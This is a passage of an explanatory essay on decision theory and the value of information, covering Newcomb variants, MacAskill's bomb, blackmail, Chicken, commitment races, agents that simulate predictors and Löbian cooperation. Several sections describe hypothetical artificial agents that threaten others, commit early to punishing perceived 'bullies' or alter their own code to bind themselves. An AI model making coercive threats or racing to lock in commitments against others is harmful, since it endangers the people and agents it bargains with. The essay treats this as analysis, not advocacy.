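| Timeless, holding fixed all she sees | −$999,000 | −$4,950 |
| Timeless, by Pearl's method | $0 | −$4,950 |
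| Updateless | $0 | $0 |

Causal and updateless agents both lose nothing by seeing what is in the boxes or how the coin landed, but for different reasons. Either way, a causal agent gets $1,000 from the boxes and nothing from the coin, while an updateless agent gets $1,000,000 from the boxes and an expected $4,950 from the coin. A theory can therefore pass Yudkowsky's test on a given problem because its followers do just as badly without the information.

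The second step of the proof fails when others respond to the looking itself. Suppose that the Predictor fills box B only for agents it expects to take that box alone without having looked inside. An agent who looks will find the box empty, even if she would take only box B whatever she saw. Anyone who would have taken one box without looking therefore loses at least $999,000 by looking, whichever theory she follows. Similarly, a neighbor who leaves parcels only with people who won't open them won't give one to someone who would open it but do nothing about the contents. *Functional Decision Theory* claims that the theory's followers never assign a negative value to information, but this claim needs the condition that nobody responds to their having it. Rivals often do respond, and some agents may hurry to commit themselves before they learn about one another.

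The proof also fails for an agent who can't trust herself to carry out her policy. Ann, in Neth's example, could plan to make the mild bet after seeing the coin and still fear that she would make the reckless one instead.

Another gap appears when an agent learns something by calculation instead of observation. Suppose the Predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent who hasn't worked out the digit gives each case a probability of 50% and would agree to pay. If she works it out and finds it is odd, she may conclude that the even case was never possible, and refuse. The calculation is then worth −$4,950 to her. To avoid this loss, she would have to treat the result as another observation and keep using her earlier odds. A participant in the discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory* pointed out that choosing a policy this way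 normally assumes an agent who already knows every logical fact. Dai left open the problem of how to handle logical uncertainty.

### The price of not updating

An updateless agent avoids losses from learning by sometimes choosing an option she can see is worse. When Yudkowsky described counterfactual mugging, he mentioned a related case from Drescher's book *Good and Real*. The boxes are transparent, and the Predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it expects the agent to take that box alone whether it looks full or empty. It errs 1% of the time. An agent who always takes box B alone can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while an agent with any other policy can expect at most $11,000. An updateless agent therefore takes box B alone even if the Predictor has erred and she can see that the box is empty, leaving behind the $1,000 in the other box.

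Yudkowsky was uneasy about what the rule implied for belief. In his example, one person wakes in a red room if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, one copy of that person wakes in a red room and an enormous number wake in green rooms. Someone who wakes in a red room might take this as strong evidence of tails, since after heads almost everyone sees green. An updateless agent acts as though the chance of tails were still 50%, which Yudkowsky called "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards".

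The philosopher William MacAskill published the best-known case against functional decision theory on Less Wrong in 2019. In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but if it contains a bomb, taking it means burning slowly to death. A Predictor that died long ago simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent sees a bomb in Left and reads in a note that the Predictor expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

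A functional reasoner takes Left. If she would take Left even on seeing a bomb there, the Predictor will almost certainly have put no bomb there. Suppose she values her life at $10 million. Before the forecast, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of 10⁷ × 10⁻²⁴ dollars, far less than a cent, while the policy of taking Right when there is a bomb costs her about $100. She would prefer the policy of taking Right only if she valued her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

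MacAskill thinks this answer is plainly wrong. He argues from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world, and of what each act will bring her, should choose the act that brings her the most. The agent can see the bomb, so she knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100. By this principle, she should take Right.

Defenders of the functional theory replied that the story places the reader in the one case in 10²⁴ where the policy of taking Left fails. Agents who would take Right lose $100 in almost every other case. This is a good reason to want to be someone who takes Left, if one could decide that before the forecast. It's a much weaker reason to take Left once the agent can see the bomb, because they can no longer benefit from the cases that went well.

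MacAskill's principle can also cost an agent money. An evidential reasoner who follows it pays $100 when she can see. Blindfolded, she would take Left, and the Predictor would have put no bomb in it, so sight costs her about $100. In the transparent-box problem, anyone who would take one box blindfolded but follows Guaranteed Payoffs once she can see loses $999,000 by being able to see. So one-boxers can't accept both MacAskill's principle and the principle that an agent should never pay to avoid free information. They have to say which they find harder to give up, and the bomb supports MacAskill's side more strongly than a forgone thousand dollars does.

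The bomb case also depends on extraordinary confidence in the Predictor. Suppose that before seeing anything, the agent thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that she had been misled and that the bomb was placed by a coin toss. The policy of taking Left would then cost her 0.0001 × 0.5 × $10 million = $500 on average, so an updateless agent with those doubts would take Right. This makes the theory less alarming in practice, but MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts and ask his question again.

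A timeless agent who uses Pearl's method can end up reasoning in a circle when she sees the bomb. If she is sure enough that her computation outputs "Left", she infers from the bomb that the Predictor has erred. Her output doesn't affect whether the Predictor erred, so she should hold the error fixed and take Right. But then she is no longer sure that her computation outputs "Left". An updateless agent avoids this because she draws no conclusion from the bomb.

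### Blackmail, fathers and simulations

Schwarz made a related complaint in his journal referee report on *Functional Decision Theory*, which he posted on his blog in 2018. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A functional reasoner may refuse, reasoning that blackmailers leave people alone if they expect them not to pay. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it.

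Defenders again reply that refusing is the better policy, but the case for it is weaker here. If ruin is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000, and a blackmailer would certainly approach someone who pays, refusing is better only if fewer than one in a million blackmailers would approach someone who refuses. Real blackmailers misjudge people far more often than that. An updateless agent who faced them would pay the dollar, so Schwarz's example counts against the theory only if blackmailers almost never approach someone who would refuse.

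In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So he has children. He gives up his happiness to secure his own existence, which he can't doubt he already has. A defender of the theory can question whether father and son really carried out the same computation, since their circumstances and wishes would differ. If they did, she has to accept the conclusion or explain why the man should take this observation into account when an agent who sees a full box should not.

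*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends the causal answer through a sequence of four problems. The first is an actual problem that involves nothing fantastic. The second is a smoking problem in which a lesion affects the decision rule a person uses. The third is a Newcomb problem in which the prediction is the same for every participant, and the fourth is the standard version. The paper holds that the causal rule gives the right answer in all four, so its opponents need to say where in the sequence they disagree. A functional reasoner can point to the fourth problem. She takes both boxes in the third, where her own output makes almost no difference to the prediction, but only one in the fourth, where the prediction depends on her computation. A causal theorist who rejects her answer still has to argue that this kind of dependence doesn't matter when it isn't causal.

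Some causal reasoners might reach the updateless choice without giving up either their rule or their practice of updating. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines this possibility. If the Predictor forecasts by running a simulation, an agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging the Predictor runs one after heads, to find out what the agent would do after tails. An agent who sees tails may then be the real person after tails or the simulated one after heads, and she gives each a probability of 50%. If she is simulated, paying causes the real person to receive $10,000. If she cares about that person's winnings as her own, she values paying at

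0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

which is exactly what the updateless agent expected before the flip. So she pays, for causal reasons. The paper proves that under certain conditions, beliefs of this kind make the policy that was best in advance acceptable to a causal reasoner.

The approach requires the agent to think she could be whatever the Predictor uses to make its forecast. That is plausible for a faithful copy, but less plausible for a rough statistical model or a calculation that no one would call a mind. The paper mentions one possible justification, that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. An agent who rejects that view and knows the Predictor used such a model or calculation has no reason to doubt that she is the real person looking at a coin that landed tails.

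## Knowing what other agents will do

Even an agent with a good policy can do worse by getting information if other people respond to her getting it, as rivals often do. The game of Chicken shows why.

### Chicken with a view of the other driver

Amy and Ben drive straight at each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Amy's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
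|---|---|---|
| Amy swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Amy goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own. Chicken has three. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and in the third, both choose at random. If Ben swerves with probability p, Amy expects 1 + 2p from swerving and 4p from going straight. These are equal when p is one half, and each driver then expects 2. Nothing distinguishes the drivers, so suppose they play this random equilibrium.

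Suppose Ben can see Amy's move before he makes his own. If Amy knows this, she goes straight, because Ben will then swerve to get 1 instead of 0. She gets 4 and he gets 1. If she doesn't know, she still swerves half the time. Ben gets 4 when she swerves and 1 when she doesn't, so he gets 2.5 on average.

Amy might also wrongly believe that Ben can see her. She then goes straight, and Ben, unaware of her belief, swerves half the time and has an expected payoff of only 0.5.

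| Ben's expected payoff | Amy thinks he can't see | Amy thinks he can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ben can't see her move | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ben can see her move | 2.5 | 1 |

Seeing the road raises Ben's payoff by 0.5 whatever Amy believes, as we would expect from Good's theorem. Amy's belief that he can see lowers his payoff by 1.5, whether or not the belief is true. When Ben can see and Amy knows it, both effects apply, so seeing has a net value of −1 to him.

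Amy doesn't have to be sure that Ben can see her. Suppose she thinks he can with probability q, and that he swerves with probability p if he can't. Her expected payoff is 4q + 4(1 − q)p from going straight and 1 + 2(1 − q)p from swerving. If q is above one quarter, going straight is better for every value of p, so she goes straight and Ben gets at most 1.

### What game theorists have proved

Ben loses by learning about Amy's move. A player can also lose by learning a fact about the world, as in an example by the economist Martin Osborne that Wheeler works through. Row picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left, Middle or Right. The world is in one of two equally likely states. With one of Osborne's numbers set at 0.1, the payoffs to Row and Column in state 1 are:

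| State 1 | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

In state 2, the Middle and Right columns change places. If neither player knows the state, Column does best with Left, which gives her 2 against Bottom, while Middle and Right each average 1.5. Row answers Left with Bottom, and each player gets 2.

If Column knows the state, she will pick Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, since that beats Left whatever Row does. Row knows she will do this and would get nothing by playing Bottom, so Row plays Top. Column then gets 0.3, which is 1.7 less than she would get if she didn't know the state. Each version of the game has only one equilibrium, so this loss doesn't depend on which equilibrium the players reach.

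George Akerlof's 1970 study of used cars, which Wheeler also discusses, has the same structure. Suppose half of all cars are good. A good car is worth 80 to a dealer and 100 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth 20 and 40. If neither can tell them apart, the dealer values a car at 50 and the buyer at 70, so they can trade at 60 and gain 10 each. If the buyer knows that the dealer can tell, she won't pay more than 70 for a car of unknown quality, and the dealer won't sell a good one for less than 80, so only bad cars are sold. At a price of 30, each side gains 10 on each bad car, or an average of 5 across all cars.

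Good's proof assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does, and Wheeler attributes such losses to the failure of this assumption. For Column, Row's move is part of the state, and it depends on whether Column has looked. Wheeler cites Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who found that many puzzles in decision theory arise from violations of this assumption.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that the usual descriptions of these examples compare equilibria of two different games, in which the other player's knowledge differs. Neyman puts both situations inside a single larger game and shows that if only one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off at equilibrium. Suppose, for example, that Amy and Ben are playing Chicken and Amy is unsure whether Ben can see. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that he can, the game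 has an equilibrium in which she still swerves half the time, and Ben expects 2.5 if he can see and 2 if he can't. If she puts the chance at 50%, she goes straight and Ben gets 1 in either case. Within each game, Ben does at least as well if he can see as if he can't.

In Neyman's result, the harm from information comes from what other players know, so a player who can't hide what she has learned may still be harmed. She doesn't need to hide it in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In these games, a player's equilibrium payoff equals the most she can guarantee herself against any opponent, and information can't lower that amount because she can ignore it. For example, someone who sees her opponent's hand early in rock-paper-scissors wins every time, even if the opponent knows she is looking.

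Players with a common interest are also safe, under a condition that Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues (2003) identified. A list of payoffs is *Pareto-optimal* if no feasible alternative gives one player more without giving another less. If exactly one list is Pareto-optimal once the players have the information, then some equilibrium gives those payoffs, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. For example, two friends may want to meet at whichever of two cafés is open today. If they don't know which one is open, the best they can do is agree on one and succeed half the time. If they know, they can always meet. They could still both go to the closed café, each expecting the other there, because the condition guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists, not that they will reach it.

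Scarsini and colleagues also prove a kind of converse. If a range of feasible payoffs has more than one Pareto-optimal list, then in some game with that range, a player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Chicken has three Pareto-optimal lists, (3, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 4), and the drivers disagree about which is best.

### When each player foresees the other's policy

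Ben might avoid his loss if Amy could predict his whole policy, and not only whether he can see her move. Suppose he can see it, and she predicts how he would respond to each move he might see.

| Ben's policy | Amy's best reply | Amy gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | Go straight | 4 | 1 |
| Do the opposite of Amy | Go straight | 4 | 1 |
| Do the same as Amy | Swerve | 3 | 3 |
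| Always go straight | Swerve | 1 | 4 |

An updateless Ben who could choose his policy with Amy's reply in mind would always go straight. Amy would foresee this and swerve. He would get 4, the same as if he were blindfolded and she foresaw that he would go straight, so being able to see the road would not leave him worse off.

But Amy can reason in the same way. She can adopt the policy of going straight whatever she predicts Ben will do, and then he does best to swerve. If both adopt such policies, they crash. If Ben's policy is instead to do whatever Amy does, they can both swerve, which is a good result for both, but this works only if she believes that he would really crash when he saw her go straight.

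Under timeless decision theory, if the drivers know that they run the same computation on the same input, each compares 3 for swerving with 0 for going straight, and both swerve. The same reasoning leads similar players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It doesn't apply when only one driver can see, because the drivers' situations then differ.

Yudkowsky admitted in 2009 that he had no general answer. His theory worked when another agent's decision depended only on the timeless agent's choice, as the Predictor's does, or when the two agents were in symmetrical positions. He didn't know how an agent should decide when each agent's decision depended on how the other's decision depended on its own. In that case, Amy can't work out her best policy until she knows how Ben's policy responds to it, and Ben has the same problem.

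He was also stuck on a bargaining problem from the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each, which all six members of the new majority prefer. But two of the agents with an eighth can join the four who have nothing and divide the pie into sixths again. Some majority can always improve on the current division, so even agents who foresee all the offers have no obvious place to stop.

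In a forum exchange that August, Yudkowsky said such cases troubled him because a rational agent should never regret having more knowledge or computing power, since she could always use the strategy she would have used with less. He described the driver whose choice the other foresees and accommodates as moving "logically first", even if that driver doesn't act first in time. Since both drivers want that position, he thought neither would get it, but he had no procedure for working out what they should do instead. Another participant objected that a timeless agent isn't free to imitate a less capable one, because similar opponents might make the same decision.

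### The cost of receiving a threat

Threats raise the same difficulty, since a threat works only on someone who hears it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. He can read the agent's code and predict its behavior perfectly. After releasing the virus, he can tell the agent that only a payment of $100 million within a day will stop it. He releases the virus only if he is sure the agent will pay.

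A causal agent that receives the demand pays, since $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If he had no way of contacting the agent, he would not release it, so being able to receive messages costs the agent $100 million. A timeless agent using Pearl's method works out that if its output were "refuse", the researcher would not have released the virus. So it refuses, and he never threatens it.

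Soares and Fallenstein set another trap for evidential agents. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher knows whether the scandal is real. He asks for $100 million in a message that explains his rule, which is to send it only in two situations: if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. Given the message, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays. It can expect to lose

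0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

An agent that refuses expects to lose only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. Before the researcher makes his prediction, an evidential agent would pay up to $99.6 million to prevent him from contacting it. Causal and timeless agents would not, because they see that paying him has no effect on whether the scandal is real.

Refusing to pay protects an agent only from people who make threats because they expect payment. If the researcher had resolved to release the virus whatever he predicted, a timeless agent that refused would lose $150 million. In 2009, Yudkowsky suggested that an agent should decide beforehand to ignore most threats and accept offers of mutually beneficial trade, so that others would gain from making offers but not threats. He called the subject "scary" and recognized that an opponent could likewise decide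 beforehand to ignore this refusal.

### Commitment races

A player who expects others to give in to commitments has a reason to make hers early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to a credible threat unless their reputation is at stake. The first of two such agents to commit can largely dictate what the other does.

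Here, an agent commits "first" if she does so before learning what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier in time. Someone who commits on Tuesday without having thought about her rival can therefore be first, even if he studied her on Monday and adapted to what he expected her to do. Learning about the other player puts an agent at a disadvantage, so each would rather commit before learning.

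Chicken shows how this can hurt both players. Suppose that before the game, each driver can either commit to going straight or wait, without knowing the other's choice. If both wait, they play the random equilibrium and each expects a payoff of 2.

| | Ben commits | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| Amy commits | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Amy waits | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

This is another game of Chicken, with a worse result for two cautious players. If the drivers again choose at random, each commits with probability 2/3 in equilibrium. Each driver's expected payoff falls from 2 to 4/3, and the chance of a crash rises from 25% to about 47%. A still earlier opportunity to commit lowers the expected payoff to about 1.09. As more such opportunities are added, it approaches 1, the payoff a driver can guarantee herself by always swerving.

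Agents may also commit to terms that each considers fair. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents who, after a little thought about game theory, commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution* would give, while the other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* as the limit. The Nash solution maximises the product of the players' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most she could have gained.

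This difference can matter, for example when Amy and Ben have to share ten hours on a machine. Amy gains 1 per hour, and Ben gains 2 per hour but has only five hours of work. If they can't agree, neither gets anything.

| | Amy's hours | Ben's hours | Amy's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6⅔ | 3⅓ | 6⅔ | 6⅔ |

If Amy has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky terms and Ben to the Nash terms, they will demand 11⅔ hours between them. Although neither wants more than a fair share, each will see the other as a bully and may carry out the punishment.

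An agent who becomes updateless is still in the commitment race. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An updateless agent's policy can specify how to respond to what she learns about others, but she has to judge that policy by beliefs she formed when she knew very little.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are rare among people today. He replies that an artificial agent could alter its code to bind itself much more firmly than a person can, and that reputation may restrain it less. Another objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and wait. He agrees that they have a reason to wait, but says the pressure to influence others pushes them to commit sooner than is good for them as a group. He holds all this tentatively and isn't certain that it will be a large problem. He once resolved to be updateless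 from then on, and is glad that he couldn't really bind himself.

### An agent who can compute the forecast

An agent can learn about another agent by calculation, without observing anything. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's Problem, *agent simulates predictor*, in which the agent has far more computing power than the Predictor. The Predictor forecasts her choice by reasoning about her code in general terms, much as a programmer can see that a program sorts lists without running it. The agent can run the Predictor's whole calculation herself.

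1. She runs the calculation and learns whether the Predictor has filled box B.
2. She derived this result without supposing anything about her own choice, so she treats it as a fixed fact whichever choice she considers.
3. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more, so she takes both.
4. The Predictor can foresee this from the way she reasons, so it has left box B empty.

A timeless agent who can compute the forecast gets $1,000, while one who can't takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The ability to compute the forecast is therefore worth −$999,000. An evidential reasoner loses the same amount by looking into transparent boxes.

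*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents Vladimir Slepnev's formal model and a companion case with a better outcome. Both the agent and the Predictor decide by searching for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and can search without limit. The other uses the much stronger axioms of set theory but searches only proofs up to a certain length. The agent tries the highest payoffs first, as in the procedure Soares and Fallenstein examined.

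| | Agent has stronger axioms | Predictor has stronger axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Who can search without limit | The Predictor | The agent |
| What the agent can prove | Box B is full if and only if she takes it alone | What the Predictor has done |
| What she takes | One box | Both boxes |
| What she gets | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The agent who gets the million can't finish the Predictor's search, but her axioms let her prove how its forecast depends on her choice. The agent who gets $1,000 can finish the Predictor's limited search, so she learns the forecast itself. If box B were full, she would prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and would take both. Since it is empty, the best outcome she can prove is $1,000, from taking both.

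A commenter on the post partly defends her choice, arguing that she may have no reason to trust the Predictor's forecast because her axioms can't prove that its axioms are consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that she can prove that taking one box pays nothing but can't prove that it pays a million.

In the formal model, the Predictor correctly foresees the agent's choice whether or not she runs a long simulation. One could call the problem unfair if the Predictor couldn't follow such a simulation. It might then leave box B empty for any agent who runs one, even an agent who would have taken only that box, so the outcome would depend on how she reasons and not just on what she decides.

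### Choosing before calculating

Choosing a policy doesn't solve this problem, because the agent has observed no more than a less capable agent has. She knows the forecast because she worked it out. When she compares the policies of taking one box and taking both, she has already proved what is in box B, so taking both looks better by $1,000.

To avoid the loss, she would have to choose using the odds she assigned before calculating, as in counterfactual mugging with the digit of pi. If those odds made the forecast very likely to match her policy, she would take one box and could safely run the calculation afterwards.

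Such odds concern mathematical facts that she hasn't yet proved, and *Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves them to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that it doesn't specify. The agent also has to know when to stop thinking and choose. She may not know that the Predictor's forecast is connected with her output if she chooses too early, but she already knows the forecast if she chooses too late. In a game against another reasoner, this decision is a commitment race.

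The danger extends beyond predictors that offer money. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game by Slepnev that Soares and Fallenstein discuss. A human plays against an updateless agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing.

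If the agent treats the human's number as fixed and writes the best reply, a human who knows this can write 9, and the agent will write 1. If the agent couldn't simulate her and she expected it to write 5, she would do best to write 5 too. Compared with that case, the agent gets 4 less because it can simulate her. The agent could instead commit to writing 5 whatever the human writes. That works if she foresees it, but if she writes 9 anyway, both get nothing.

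### Simulation as a way to build trust

The power to predict can also help both players. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. Suppose Amy can trust Ben with some money or walk away, which leaves both with nothing. If she trusts him and he is honest, each gains 1. If he cheats, he gains 2 and she loses 1. Without simulation, Ben would cheat, so Amy walks away.

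Now suppose Amy can pay c to find out what Ben will do before she decides. If she always simulated him, he would always be honest and she would be wasting her money, but if she never did, he would cheat. In one equilibrium, she simulates him half the time and otherwise trusts him blindly, while he cheats with probability c. Ben's expected payoff is then 1 and Amy's is 1 − 2c. If c is 0.1, her ability to simulate him is worth 0.8 to her on average and 1 to him.

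Simulation helps here because the only obstacle is Amy's lack of trust. In Chicken, a driver who can freely simulate the other is in the same position as Ben with his view of the road, and gets 1 if the other driver knows about this ability. In some games, simulation leaves both players worse off. Suppose Ben can stay at home, which leaves both with 0, or come to trade with a jewel hidden in one of two bags. Amy will snatch a bag. If she picks the right one, she gets 3 and he loses 3. If she picks the wrong one, she gets 1 and he gets 5. When she has to guess, she expects 2 and he expects 1, so he comes. If she can simulate him for free, she would know which bag to snatch, so he stays at home. Amy would be better off if she could prove that she couldn't simulate him.

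*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* proves that it is computationally hard to decide in general whether simulation gives a game an equilibrium that improves on every equilibrium it had before. The problem is at least as hard as many that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution, though people can still work out particular cases.

### Proofs, disclosure and softer commitments

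Players who can read each other's code may be able to cooperate without running simulations that never end. Suppose two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the claim would be true. Löb's theorem, which caused the program with the two bills to err, then implies that the proof exists. Both programs find it and cooperate. A program that always defects can't exploit them, because no proof shows that it cooperates.

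Löb's original theorem concerns systems with unlimited time and memory. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for systems with limited resources and applies it to agents who write proofs about each other. This resolves the regress that troubled Yudkowsky in games where both sides can recognise the same good outcome, but it doesn't determine which of several competing outcomes they will reach. If Amy's program looks for a proof that Ben will accept 3⅓ hours on the machine, and Ben's looks for a proof that Amy will accept 5, both searches may fail.

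Private information causes another kind of failure, which Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have tried to repair by letting agents disclose what they know on conditions. Suppose Amy and Ben dispute a prize worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 20. Ben wins a fight 70% of the time if he is strong and 30% if he is weak. Fighting is therefore worth 50 to a strong Ben and 10 to a weak one. Amy thinks there is a 60% chance that he is weak, and can make one offer. If she offers 50, he will always accept and she keeps 50. If she offers 10, only a weak Ben accepts, and she expects

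0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58

So she offers 10, and they fight whenever he is strong. If a strong Ben could prove his strength, they could agree on 70 for him and 30 for her, and each would be 20 better off than after a fight. But the proof might reveal his plans and help her beat him. A conditional device would show her the proof only if she had already bound herself to the agreed division. Amy and Ben would still have to settle on those terms, and a weak Ben might lose because disclosing nothing would reveal that he is weak.

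Other proposals try to make commitment races less dangerous. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, first argued that a superintelligent agent could resist influence by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument and narrowed the claim: if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposal might still prevent a disaster.

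The shared machine shows how a softer commitment could do this. Amy thinks Ben deserves a gain of 6⅔, but he demands five hours, which are worth 10 to him. She could accept his demand with probability just under two thirds. He would then expect slightly less than 6⅔, so he wouldn't profit from demanding more than she considers fair. They would still reach agreement almost two thirds of the time, whereas a flat refusal would always leave both with nothing. This policy limits the damage from an honest disagreement about fairness, but it doesn't remove Ben's reason to announce an extreme standard early and hope Amy adapts to it.

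In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off as in the original, however they would have played it. Suppose Amy and Ben hire chauffeurs to play Chicken for them and install a barrier that stops the cars if both go straight, so that each employer gets 1 instead of 0. If the chauffeurs drive as they would without the barrier, each employer's expected payoff rises from 2 to 2.25. But if the chauffeurs take the barrier into account, going straight is never worse for them than swerving and is better whenever the other might swerve, so both will go straight and each employer will get 1.
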